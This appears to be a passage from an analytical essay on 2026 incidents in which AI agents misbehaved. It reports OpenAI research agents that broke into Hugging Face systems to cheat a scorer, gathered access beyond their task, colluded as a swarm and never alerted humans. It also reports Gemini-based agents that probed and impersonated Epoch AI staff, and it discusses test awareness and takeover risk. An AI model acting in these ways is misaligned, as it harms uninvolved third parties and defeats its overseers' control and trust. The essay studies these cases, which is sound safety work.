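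The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" also describe text that the agents wrote while working, which may not fully record what caused their actions. Still, the investigators report no agent that hated Hugging Face or enjoyed power over it, so the incident gives little support to the idea that models inherited a human wish to dominate.

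The agents' behavior supports instrumental convergence. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they often gathered access and abilities that might be useful later, without a specific plan for them. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access, though their goal was only to pass a test. She added that similar cheating a year earlier usually lasted minutes, while some of these projects lasted days.

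It is less clear how much of this the agents worked out for themselves. OpenAI found that agents in a training run that contributed to the research model had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had rewarded them for it. The agents may therefore have sought access partly out of habit. Cotra thinks they combined such habits with general planning, since nothing in training resembled the whole attack.

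Before the incident, Carlsmith observed in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for recognisable goals, such as finishing the task. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange goal of its own. The Hugging Face agents fit his description, because people also cheat to pass tests. That is some evidence against the more alien motives that pessimists expect, although having a familiar motive did not stop the agents from causing the incident.

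### Loyalty to the swarm

The agents were unusually generous to each other. Some tried risky experiments to learn about the scorer, knowing that failure would end their own chances of completing their task. Other agents recruited them and pressed them to go through with it. One hesitated because it could still have worked for a long time, but concluded that its own prospects were close to zero anyway and that sacrifice was "rational". In another message, an agent agreed to an experiment on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath", the video game term for a death the player can't undo.

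Their generosity had limits. One agent planned to tamper with its own submission to test an idea, but deleted the plan minutes before finishing, after estimating that the tampering could make it fail and that the others would learn very little from it. Cotra told Patel that the agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one, "in a very human way".

People are rarely so generous with strangers, though. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that humans have historically been very bad at this kind of cooperation, and that AI systems may be better and much faster at it. Patel suggested that developers might have rewarded agents in training for their group's success, which would act rather like shared genes. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of its training agents to work in teams.

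The cooperation among machines that Millidge hoped for can evidently arise, but this case also supports the reply he accepted, that this cooperation doesn't have to include humans. The agents made sacrifices for one another while breaking into the computers of people who had done nothing to them.

Observers disagree about how human this behavior was. Cotra stressed the agents' human concepts, such as sacrifice and the collective, which she attributed to pre-training. She attributed their determination to reinforcement learning and called their drives "in many ways" alien. An online post, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, argues that the agents had an "inhumanly narrow" view of the world, in which all that mattered was satisfying whoever graded them. The two readings are compatible, since the agents could have taken their language and tactics from human writing while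 reinforcement learning gave them an aim that hardly anyone would break the law for.

### Agents that held back

Some agents did show restraint. One came across the attack, called it "malicious activity" and stayed out. Another could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, although it kept using stolen access. A third thought of emailing a real researcher to ask for data, but first asked the other agents to consent or object. It dropped the idea after one objected that this would be manipulating a person.

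These scruples look like human ones, and they sometimes changed what agents did, which is the best evidence in the incident for inherited restraint. But they rarely changed much. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, often after noting that it was outside their instructions. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People often excuse themselves in the same way, so the agents may have learned the excuse, as well as the scruple, from human writing.

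No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything and didn't look for one. This weakens Carlsmith's hope that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, the others would help deal with them. Patel thought the agents failed to alert anyone partly because they were copies of the same model with similar instructions, and so behaved "like one guy".

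The 90% figure overstates how prone the model was to join an attack, because the agents on the message board had usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat and were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. The evidence also has gaps. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack, to read about 1,300 very long records. They didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying but weren't confident that they would have.

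### Tasks that can't be done

The agents seem to have broken out more because their tasks were impossible than because the tasks involved hacking. Cotra mentioned a biology task in which OpenAI had left out a tool or supplied a broken one, and the agent also broke out of its restrictions. In terms of Carlsmith's account of when an AI would go rogue, the best permitted option was to fail, which training had taught the agents to avoid. If an agent gains nothing by giving up and loses nothing if a break-in fails, even a 1% chance of success makes the break-in worth trying.

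According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, a company called Trajectory Labs ran an experiment in October 2026 in which it told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. It also repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. The problems were supposedly part of a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for passwords and private records, and some posed as Epoch AI staff.

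Epoch AI set up a decoy for the agents to query and a channel for writing to its employees. In three hours it counted 36,411 requests and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised that it was a copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

Nobody had told the agents to break in or to impersonate anyone. But the instruction never to give up was extreme, and a person who followed it literally would also end up doing something foolish. The result supports the expectation that AI agents will pursue goals with little restraint, at least when their operators have done their best to remove the option of stopping. Such problems are not limited to one developer. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception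 during safety tests* reported on a British safety evaluation in which agents based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online.

### Why stronger systems might behave differently

Most present models are polite because their developers trained them to be. A refusal to blackmail an executive may come from a kind character learned from human writing or from later training on similar cases, and how the model behaves in a situation that training never covered could depend on which. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models how many rounds they would play, partly because of a related worry that a model might have read that cooperation brings better results in repeated games. The same doubt applies to bad behaviour. OpenAI had rewarded cheating by mistake, and the low rates that Gray Swan measured in later models suggest that developers can correct much of this. Neither the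 July agents nor GPT-6.1 Sol's 50 refusals therefore show whether stronger models will cheat.

Models can also recognise tests, though this does not always have the effect Amodei warned of. The Hugging Face agents knew they were being tested and behaved worse because they were trying to pass. Patel asked why they cared, since a test, unlike training, gives a model no further reward. Cotra answered that an AI that tried hard only in training would be useless to its makers, who would keep training until they had one that tried hard everywhere. Developers therefore have a reason to select for persistence, even if they also want restraint. A model may behave better or worse in a test than it would elsewhere.

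The most serious limitation is that none of these systems could have taken everything and kept it. In the games, a model could win only tokens. The Hugging Face agents lost their access when the company cancelled their credentials, and OpenAI could end their runs. The risk of failure could be enough to hold present systems back, as in Carlsmith's calculation, so their good behaviour shows little about what they would do with a 99% chance of success. Their bad behaviour is limited evidence too, because most of it was done to complete a short task, and none of the agents examined in July was trying to gain lasting control.

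Cotra still finds the trend worrying. She writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with agents taking over the company that made them. This estimate is a personal judgment on a scale that is hard to interpret, but it rests on observed changes in how many agents cooperated, how long their projects lasted and how far they were willing to go. She also thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

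A decisive test would offer an AI complete and permanent control, and nobody could run it safely. SovSim comes closest by letting one agent take everything left in a simulated lake, but both the agent and its developers can tell that the lake isn't real.
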